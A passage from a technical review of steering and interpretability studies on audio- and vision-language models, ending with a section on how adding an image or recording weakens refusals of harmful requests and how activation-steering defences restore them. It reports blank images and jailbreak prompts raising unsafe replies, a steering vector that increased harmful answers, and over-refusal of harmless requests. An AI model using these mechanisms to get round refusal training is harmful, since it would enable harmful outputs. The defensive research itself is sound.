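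Gao and colleagues then copied hidden states from the run without the text into the run with it. Copying the last token's state restored the recording's answer in 81% of the cases they selected for this test, while copying the audio tokens' states restored it in none. In the prompt they show, the recording comes before the text, so the audio tokens can't attend to the text and have the same states in both runs. Copying them couldn't have changed the answer, so the second result doesn't support their claim that the failure isn't in perception. The last-token result helps show where the answer changes, but as in *MoGround*, the copy may transfer a finished answer.

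### A listening signal from attention heads

Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, look for audio-specialist heads, the counterparts of the visual heads in vision-language models. They study Qwen2-Audio and R1-AQA, a version trained further on questions about sound. For each of a model's 1,024 heads, they measure $a_i$, the share of attention that the last prompt token gives to the audio tokens. They then use a separate set of calibration questions to calculate the correlation $\rho_i$ between this share and whether the model answers correctly.

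The 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, form the specialist set. Their combined attention gives a listening signal for each question:

$$A = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i a_i}{\sum_i |\rho_i|}$$

A head with a negative correlation lowers the signal when it attends more to the recording. Some "specialists" may therefore be heads that attend more to sound when the model answers wrongly.

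The signal predicted correct answers better than one built from random heads. It was also higher on questions where replacing the recording with silence changed the model's answer. This is better evidence that the signal tracks the use of sound, because a correlation with correctness could reflect how easy a question is.

### Steering with the difference between a recording and silence

To build the steering vector, Glazer and colleagues run the model twice on the same question, once with the recording and once with silence of equal length. At each layer $\ell$ that contains specialist heads, they subtract the last token's hidden state in the silent run from its state in the run with sound. They combine the differences and add the result to the final layer's hidden state:

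$$s = \sum_\ell w_\ell\left(h_\ell^{\text{sound}} - h_\ell^{\text{silence}}\right), \qquad h' = h_{\text{final}}^{\text{sound}} + \beta s$$

The weight $w_\ell$ is the fraction of all specialist heads that are in layer $\ell$, so a layer with four of the 20 has a weight of 0.2. The heads only determine which layers to use and how much each counts. The vector contains everything the recording changed in those layers, and it is different for every question.

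They tested the method on the 1,000 questions in MMAU's test-mini set, which cover speech, music and environmental sounds. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the option letter with the highest next-token score. They chose $\beta$ using the calibration questions.

| Method | Qwen2-Audio | R1-AQA |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.20% | 64.50% |
| Differences in random heads' outputs | 49.42% | 64.02% |
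| Best single layer | 53.82% | 65.21% |
| Differences in specialist heads' outputs | 54.30% | 67.80% |
| Layers weighted by specialist heads | 57.25% | 69.40% |

Qwen2-Audio's gain of about 8 points came mostly from speech questions, where it improved by 14.1 points, compared with about 5 for sounds and music. R1-AQA improved most on questions about environmental sounds, by 7.5 points.

Using 20 random heads to choose the layers gave gains of only 2.2 and 2.0 points, compared with 8.0 and 4.9 for the specialist heads. But the random heads came from all layers, as in the tests of visual heads. Qwen2-Audio's specialist heads all lie between layers 14 and 26, so they may help mainly by selecting the middle and upper layers.

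The edit also comes after all the model's layers, so it can't make them process sound differently. If the vector used only the final layer's difference, then apart from the last normalisation, the new scores would be

$$z' = (1+\beta)\,z^{\text{sound}} - \beta\,z^{\text{silence}}$$

This is contrastive decoding with silence instead of a distorted picture. Gao and colleagues use a related method, audio-aware decoding, as a baseline. Comparing it with specialist steering on MMAU would show what the earlier layers contribute.

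As with GeoPID, part of the gain may come from overcoming a preference for one option letter. Any such preference is present in both runs, so subtraction removes it from the vector. The edit therefore strengthens the recording's effect relative to the preference.

MMAU questions don't include written claims that conflict with the recording, so the results don't show whether steering would reduce the errors in ALME. Glazer and colleagues found that performance fell when $\beta$ was too large, but they report no results outside MMAU. Testing questions that depend on written instructions would be important, because a stronger response to sound could make a model follow those instructions less closely.

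### Separate circuits for text and sound

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) directly examine conflicts between audio and text in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They look for a circuit, meaning a set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that is enough to perform a task. They adapt their test items from ALME and use synthetic speech so that either the recording or the text can contain the altered statement.

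To find the text circuit, they compare text-only prompts that differ in one fact, such as whether stations are open or closed. The audio circuit comes from the same comparison with spoken statements. Patching every component separately would take too long, so they estimate the effect of each component $v$:

$$S(v) = \left(a_v^{\text{original}} - a_v^{\text{altered}}\right)\cdot \bar g_v$$

Here $a_v$ is the component's activation, and $\bar g_v$ measures how strongly that activation affects the score difference between the two answers, averaged over five inputs between the altered and the original. Cho and colleagues rank the components by the size of $S(v)$, keep the top ones, and replace the activations of the rest with those from the altered prompt. The circuit is the smallest top-ranked set that preserves more than 80% of the original score difference. It contains 20% of the components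 in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox, so neither is especially small.

In Qwen2-Audio, the two circuits hardly overlapped at the tokens that carry the statement, but overlapped substantially at the question and at the position where the answer forms. Swapping the parts that process the statement reduced performance to near chance in both models, while swapping the later parts largely preserved it. Text and sound therefore seem to need different early processing but share many of the components that produce the answer.

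Cho and colleagues then gave the models conflicting statements and replaced each circuit's activations with average values at the tokens where that circuit operates. The table shows how often the model chose the recording's answer, averaged over changes of adjective, negation, number and time.

| Model | Nothing removed | Text circuit removed | Audio circuit removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
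| Qwen2-Audio | 38.5% | 78.3% | 21.8% | 48.8% |
| Ultravox | 28.3% | 90.3% | 2.8% | 39.5% |

On adjectives, for example, removing the text circuit raised Qwen2-Audio's rate from 33% to 82%. This shows that information about the recording's answer remained available. Cho and colleagues also conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses sound, but competition between the two would give the same result. If sound adds 2 to the score for one answer and text adds 3 to the score for the other, the model gives the answer supported by the text. Removing the text's contribution switches the model to the other answer, even though sound contributed 2 all along. To demonstrate suppression, an experiment would have to show that sound's contribution shrinks when the contradictory text is present.

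### Copying late audio states into early layers

Removing a circuit would damage the model's language abilities, so Cho and colleagues use a milder correction called back-patching. They run the model once and record the audio tokens' hidden states in a late layer, then run it again and replace the states in an earlier layer with the recorded ones. In Qwen2-Audio, they often copy from layer 31, the last layer, into one of the first four.

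Back-patching may help because it lets text tokens use the last layer's audio states from an early layer onwards. In an ordinary run, no text token can use these states, because no attention follows the last layer. But hidden states often grow larger with depth, so the edit may also work by making the audio tokens unusually large. Rescaling the copied states to their normal size would separate these two effects.

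Across eight languages, the share of answers that followed the recording rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. Cho and colleagues used 50 items to choose the layers for each language and type of conflict, then tested them on 100 others. Always copying from layer 31 to layer 3 in Qwen2-Audio also helped on average, though the gains varied. They could test natural voices in only one direction of conflict, where the average gain was 13 points for Qwen2-Audio and 2 for Ultravox.

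The reference point is 50%, where the model follows the recording and the text equally often. A model that answers at random would also score 50%, so this score alone can't rule out that back-patching damaged the model. When recording and text agreed, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at about 92%, which makes general damage unlikely. But the text alone could supply those answers, so back-patching might still have made the model process audio less accurately. Questions with only a recording would test this.

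Gao and colleagues correct the output scores instead of the hidden states. Their method, GACL, also runs the model twice, with and without the accompanying text:

$$z' = z^{\text{both}} + \alpha\left(z^{\text{sound}} - z^{\text{both}}\right), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The strength $\alpha$ is zero when the two runs give the same answer. Otherwise, it rises with the model's confidence in the answer it gives without the text. Averaged over five models and four tasks, GACL raised accuracy on conflicts by 45.8 points and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points when the text was correct. Always using the answer from sound alone raised accuracy on conflicts by more, but lowered it by 13.3 points when the text was correct.

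The same rule also worked with pictures on MC2, where it raised Qwen3-VL-2B's image-following accuracy from 43.0% to 83.5%. These large gains depend on someone knowing which part of the prompt competes with the recording or picture and removing it for the second run, which makes the problem easier.

### When sound competes with video

Models that take video and sound can rely mostly on the picture even when asked about the sound. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* with 500 videos, half of which had their soundtracks replaced. They asked a model, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, to describe the picture and sound, and an AI judge compared the descriptions with human captions. The audio score was 60% for the original videos and 23% for the mismatched ones. In one example, the picture shows a helicopter while the soundtrack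 contains a crying baby and a child talking, and the model reports a "clear and distinct" helicopter.

The researchers looked for the missing sounds by using the logit lens to convert the audio tokens' hidden states into words. The words included sound sources such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. On the mismatched videos, these words scored 61.4% for coverage of the real sounds, compared with 23% for the descriptions. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because words collected from many audio tokens have many chances to include the right sound.

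According to the paper's abstract, this information is in intermediate layers, but in its experiments, meaningful words appear mainly in the last five layers. Information that appears so late may have few chances to affect the answer. Back-patching would be a natural way to test this here too.

Selvakumar and colleagues then blocked attention from the words being generated to either the audio or the video tokens, nine layers at a time, and asked the model only what it could hear. On mismatched videos, blocking the audio tokens in the final layers lowered the audio score by up to half, while blocking the video tokens there raised it by roughly half. The model therefore relies on sound in these layers, even though its attention to the audio tokens is close to zero after the first few layers. Video also interferes with the description of sound, though again the test can't distinguish whether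 it suppresses the audio information or competes with it.

When the videos kept their original soundtracks, blocking sound lowered the audio score by only about 10%. The model could apparently infer most sounds from the picture, so its weak use of sound can go unnoticed in tests on ordinary videos.

It may be possible to edit the model at an earlier layer. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* reports that 21 heads involved in resolving conflicts in VideoLLaMA 2 lie in layers 15 to 18, before the answer becomes fixed at around layer 25.

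To find where the bias comes from, Selvakumar and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni with its vision-language counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL, which received the video but no sound. At each step, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the same request and the words Qwen2.5-Omni had already written. Of the words Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds, 66.1% were Qwen2.5-VL's first choice and 85.4% were among its top three. However, Qwen2.5-Omni's correct mention of the child speaking was much less predictable without sound.

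This fits the idea that the model learned in training to describe sounds from pictures, but it doesn't show that training caused the bias. Half the videos had matching soundtracks, and for those, predicting the sound from the picture is often correct. The words already written can also make the next word easy to guess. Selvakumar and colleagues say only that the bias may come from vision-heavy training. Training two otherwise identical models, one of them on many videos with mismatched soundtracks, would test the cause directly.

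### Concepts that sound and text share

Strengthening sound could also disturb concepts that the model uses for text. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for such concepts in three models. For a label such as "angry", they take each feed-forward neuron's average activation on angry voices, subtract its average for the other emotions, and rank the neurons by the difference. They do the same with written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry". They call the neurons near the top of both rankings cross-modal concept neurons.

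Comparing whole activation vectors would have hidden most of this connection. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a match between the audio and text labels explained only 0.9% of the variation in cosine similarity, but 25.0% of the variation in neuron-set overlap.

Two interventions show that the models use these neurons. First, Lin and colleagues computed the difference between two labels' activations on text alone, then added it to the shared neurons while the model processed sound. For 42 of 72 labels, this raised the rate of the target answer significantly more than editing random neurons did. With "happy" as the target, the edit could make Qwen2.5-Omni report a happy speaker for every silent recording, compared with 20% of recordings without the edit and 45% with the best set of random neurons.

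The second intervention switched off the shared neurons. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on emotion began to fall once about 1,600 neurons were off, while accuracy on three unrelated sound tasks held until about 72,000 were off. The target task failed first in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

Both exceptions were in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where steering also worked for only 7 of 24 labels. That model receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech, and the transcript can reveal the spoken language even when the shared neurons are off. This doesn't explain the exception for animal sounds, which almost never come with a transcript.

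Strengthening sound will probably always affect these shared concepts to some degree, since a model has to connect an angry voice to the word "angry" before it can report the anger. The difference between a recording and silence is likely to include these concepts, so adding it would strengthen them along with anything specific to sound. The risk is that enough activity in the shared neurons can make a model report something that isn't audible, as with the silent recordings.

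Steering only at the audio tokens also worked, and it could limit the disturbance because it directly changes only those tokens. Neurons that respond strongly to a sound but not to its description are another possible target. Lin and colleagues found that switching off the neurons most specific to audio did about as much damage as switching off the shared ones, but they didn't test whether amplifying the audio-specific neurons improves recognition.

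Their control tasks all involve sound, so they don't show how the edits affect the model's handling of text about the same concept. A direct test would use recordings in which the words and the tone of voice express different emotions. Chen, Guo and colleagues found in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* that six audio-language models relied mainly on the words when judging emotion. A useful edit would make a model report anger more often when the voice is angry, but not when a calm voice reads angry words.

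## How adding an image shifts refusals, and how the shift is corrected

Many language models learn during training to refuse harmful requests, but adding an image or recording to the prompt can change how often they refuse. An edit that makes a model rely more on images or sound might therefore change its refusals as well as its answers. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models that refuse a harmful written request but answer it when an image is added.

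### Why a picture can weaken refusal

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave three models the same harmful requests with and without pictures. Their main dataset, VLSafe, contains 1,110 requests with harmful wording, paired with harmless pictures that aren't needed to answer them. An AI judge counted the unsafe replies.

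| Model | Request only | With a caption | With a blank picture | With the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 5.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 38.5% | 31.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1% | 5.3% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

A blank picture affected refusals about as much as a real one, so the picture's content can't be the main cause. The same models still refuse almost every request that comes without a picture, which suggests that visual training didn't remove their ability to refuse.

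A likelier explanation is that the models learned refusal from text. Image and text inputs occupy partly separate regions of activation space, and the later layers may not respond to signs of harm in a region that refusal training never covered. When Liu and colleagues plotted the last token's hidden states, prompts with images were clearly separated from prompts without them.

Adding an image can raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on the model. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image made four hosted models refuse more often but lowered Pixtral-12B's refusal rate by 33 percentage points. A separate problem arises when the harm appears only in the image. According to *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the computations behind refusal are not sensitive enough to dangerous visual details.

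### Reversing the shift from a blank picture

Liu and colleagues' correction, CMRM, uses the last prompt token's hidden state from three runs: one with the real picture, one with a meaningless picture such as a blank one, and one with no picture. It then reverses the shift that the blank picture causes:

$$h' = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

The paper's final equation has a minus sign, which would enlarge the shift, but its derivation gives the plus sign used here.

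For example, suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents how harmful the request appears, the second whether there is an image, and the third what the image shows. Let $h_{\text{text}} = (4, 0, 0)$, $h_{\text{blank}} = (1, 3, 0)$ and $h_{\text{image}} = (1, 3, 2)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected state is $(4, 0, 2)$. The harm coordinate returns to its text-only value of 4, and the coordinate for the image's content stays at 2.

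One version of CMRM computes the difference for each request. Another uses PCA to find one shared direction from many requests. Both edit the activations at every layer and leave the weights unchanged. The table gives results on VLSafe and on 330 jailbreak prompts, which people wrote to get around refusal training. Each jailbreak prompt is paired with a related photograph. LLaVA-Bench rates open-ended answers about photographs relative to reference answers, and ScienceQA measures accuracy on science questions.

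| Model | Correction | Unsafe, VLSafe | Unsafe, jailbreak prompts | LLaVA-Bench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 61.5% | 21.5% | 79.2 | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shared | 5.4% | 8.3% | 78.7 | 65.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Per request | 3.2% | 4.6% | 77.3 | 66.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 31.8% | 12.4% | 89.7 | 73.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Shared | 5.0% | 4.9% | 90.5 | 73.2% |
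| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Per request | 0.8% | 3.0% | 89.6 | 72.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | None | 57.1% | 19.3% | 92.3 | 66.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | Shared | 1.9% | 3.8% | 90.1 | 65.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | Per request | 1.5% | 1.1% | 91.4 | 66.1% |

Unsafe replies fell sharply, and no visual score dropped by more than about two points. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to the problem.

Liu and colleagues also varied the strength $\alpha$ of the shared correction from 0.7 to 1.2. On VLSafe, ShareGPT4V's unsafe rate fell steeply between 0.7 and 0.9 and levelled off at about 2% when $\alpha$ reached 1. They warn that higher strengths make models less useful, but illustrate this with sample replies and don't report visual scores at each strength.

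Liu and colleagues' sample replies to a harmful question about skiing raise a doubt about the low unsafe rates. With the per-request correction at a strength of 0.7, the model refuses and explains why. At a strength of 1, it replies, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." A judge would count both replies as safe, but only the first shows that the model recognised the harm.

The correction sometimes also reduces unsafe replies by more than reversing the shift should. ShareGPT4V gave unsafe replies to 10.2% of the jailbreak prompts as text alone and 8.3% with a caption, but 1.1% with a picture and the per-request correction. Editing every layer may cause this overshoot, because the residual stream carries each correction into later layers that are also corrected. Liu and colleagues don't test whether the corrected models refuse harmless requests more often.

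### Separating the refusal signal from the picture's content

The shift that a picture causes includes information the model needs to answer questions about it. Replacing the hidden state with its text-only version would undo the whole shift, but it would also remove the picture's information from that position. CMRM is meant to avoid this by reversing only the shift that a blank picture causes. But in the example, it still sets the second coordinate to zero, and later layers may need that coordinate to interpret the picture's content.

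Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, try to remove only the part that affects refusal. From text prompts, they compute a difference-of-means direction $u$ that points from harmful to harmless requests. Their method, ShiftDC, then has the model write a caption for the picture and runs the prompt again with the caption in its place:

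$$h' = h_{\text{image}} - \big(u \cdot (h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}})\big)\,u$$

This sets the component along $u$ to its value in the caption run, the same swap that Minder and colleagues used for context and stored knowledge. In the example, if $u$ lies along the first coordinate and $h_{\text{caption}}$ is $(4, 0, 2)$, the result is $(4, 3, 2)$. Unlike CMRM, ShiftDC keeps the second coordinate.

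Zou and colleagues found that adding pictures moved hidden states towards the harmless side. A probe trained on text classified as safe about 70% of the harmful prompts that included pictures. The average shift had a cosine similarity with $u$ of above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused.

On one set of pictures containing harmful text, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful replies from 69.3% to 39.7%. The model's score on the visual benchmark MM-Vet barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4, whereas a defence that replaces pictures with captions lowered it to 25.4. These results support at least a partial separation between refusals and visual ability. However, the caption that ShiftDC uses as a reference point can put a danger in the picture into words, so ShiftDC's edit may transfer the model's recognition of harm as well as correct a shift.

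*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) reports a less clean separation. Its refusal direction also comes from text, but points the opposite way, from accepted harmless requests to refused harmful ones. In Gemma 3, both harmless and harmful pictures had a large component along this direction, so amplifying that component risks making the model refuse any picture.

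Their method, MARS, first subtracts the average hidden state for randomly coloured images. It then steers towards refusal only if what remains has a positive component along the refusal direction. The table shows its effect on Molmo2, which they asked to caption harmless and harmful pictures. MMMU-Pro is a demanding test of visual understanding and reasoning.

| Edit to Molmo2 | Harmless pictures refused | Harmful pictures refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
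|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 34.8% |
| MARS without the subtraction | 99.2% | 97.1% | 30.1% |
| MARS | 7.3% | 68.1% | 34.8% |

Without subtracting the average, Molmo2 refused to caption almost every harmless picture, but its MMMU-Pro accuracy fell by less than five points. Subtracting the average prevents most of these refusals, which suggests that much of the overlap between pictures and refusal is a constant offset. The remaining 7.3% may come from parts that vary between pictures.

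Qwen3.5 had the opposite pattern. With MARS, it refused only 0.6% of harmless pictures, but its MMMU-Pro accuracy fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to unnecessary refusals. The refusal rate on one kind of harmless request may therefore not predict the rate on another.

A hidden state's component along a text-derived direction isn't enough to predict refusal. In Gemma 3, harmless pictures had a large component along the refusal direction, but the model refused only 0.1% of them without steering.

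### Steering audio-language models towards refusal

Audio-language models can also answer harmful spoken requests that they would refuse in text. One remedy is to add a refusal vector to the hidden states. But adding the same vector for every request also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless ones, especially those that resemble harmful requests.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SARSteer* with pairs of similarly worded spoken questions. In one pair, the harmful question asks how to fake a bank statement, and the harmless question asks how to get an official one. They first tried two defensive prompts, AdaShield and FSD, on Qwen2-Audio. AirBench is a general test of audio understanding, scored from 1 to 10.

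| Prompt | Harmful questions refused | Similar harmless questions refused | AirBench questions refused | AirBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 7.43 |
| AdaShield | 75.6% | 36.0% | 2.8% | 7.39 |
| FSD | 90.0% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 7.31 |

FSD nearly tripled refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful requests, but it lowered the AirBench score by only 0.12 because few AirBench questions are of this kind.

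Steering with vectors computed from speech also failed. Adding a vector pointing from harmful to harmless questions raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 84.0%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the way harmful and harmless questions separate at every layer when spoken. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes harmful questions look harmless, much as pictures do in Zou and colleagues' account, but this can't explain why a vector pointing from answered to refused harmful questions produced an even higher rate, 90.8%.

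SARSteer therefore gets its refusal vector from text. It appends the sentence "I cannot assist with that." to harmful spoken questions and takes the difference between the average hidden states with and without it. To protect harmless questions, it applies PCA to the hidden states of 100 of them and keeps the top ten directions as the columns of $U$. It then removes those directions from the refusal vector $v$ and adds what remains:

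$$v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,v, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_\perp$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the edit leaves a hidden state's components along those ten directions unchanged. It still shifts every question's hidden state by the same amount, so any difference in its effect on harmful and harmless questions must come from how later layers respond. Without the removal step, the edit prevented about as many harmful answers but struck a worse balance between refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones.

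Lin and colleagues measure that balance by averaging the share of harmful questions refused and the share of similar harmless questions not refused.

| Model | Harmful answers | Balanced refusal rate | AirBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% → 10.8% | 70.2% → 80.0% | 7.43 → 7.53 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% → 10.0% | 61.4% → 88.8% | 7.20 → 7.10 |

The balanced rate can improve even if a model refuses more harmless questions. Qwen2-Audio's 80.0% after steering means that its refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions are 60 points apart. It could have refused 60% of harmful questions and no harmless ones, or all harmful questions and 40% of harmless ones. Before steering, it refused 21.6% of harmless questions, so the balanced rate doesn't show whether steering raised or lowered that figure.

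The refusal rates are also rough because they depend on matching words in the replies. The list of refusal signals includes "avoid" and "Hello!", so a helpful reply containing either one could count as a refusal.

### Testing refusals when reliance changes

Edits that change how much a model relies on an image or recording could affect refusals in the same ways. GeoPID amplifies directions along which image tokens vary, and Glazer and colleagues add the difference between a recording and silence. If either edit overlaps with the model's refusal direction, the model may refuse more or less often. Comparing a recording with silence, or a picture with a blank one, should reduce this risk because it cancels the shift that any recording or picture would cause, though the remaining content may still affect refusal.

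No study considered here directly tests an edit designed to change how much a model relies on pictures, using both harmful and harmless requests, though one may exist. The closest is *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025), which measures how far a picture moves the last token along the refusal direction and reweights tokens as a defence. The defence is meant to restore refusal, so the paper doesn't address what happens when someone increases reliance on pictures to make answers more accurate.

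A direct test could use pairs like those in SARSteer and present each request with no picture, a blank picture and a relevant picture. Applying the edit to each version at several strengths, in both directions, would show the strength at which refusals begin to change. The results should include separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, even if accuracy stays the same.

The test also needs to separate refusals on safety grounds from refusals of harmless questions that the picture can't answer, as *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) does. An edit that reduces reliance on the picture could make a model refuse more of these harmless questions without making it refuse more harmful requests.
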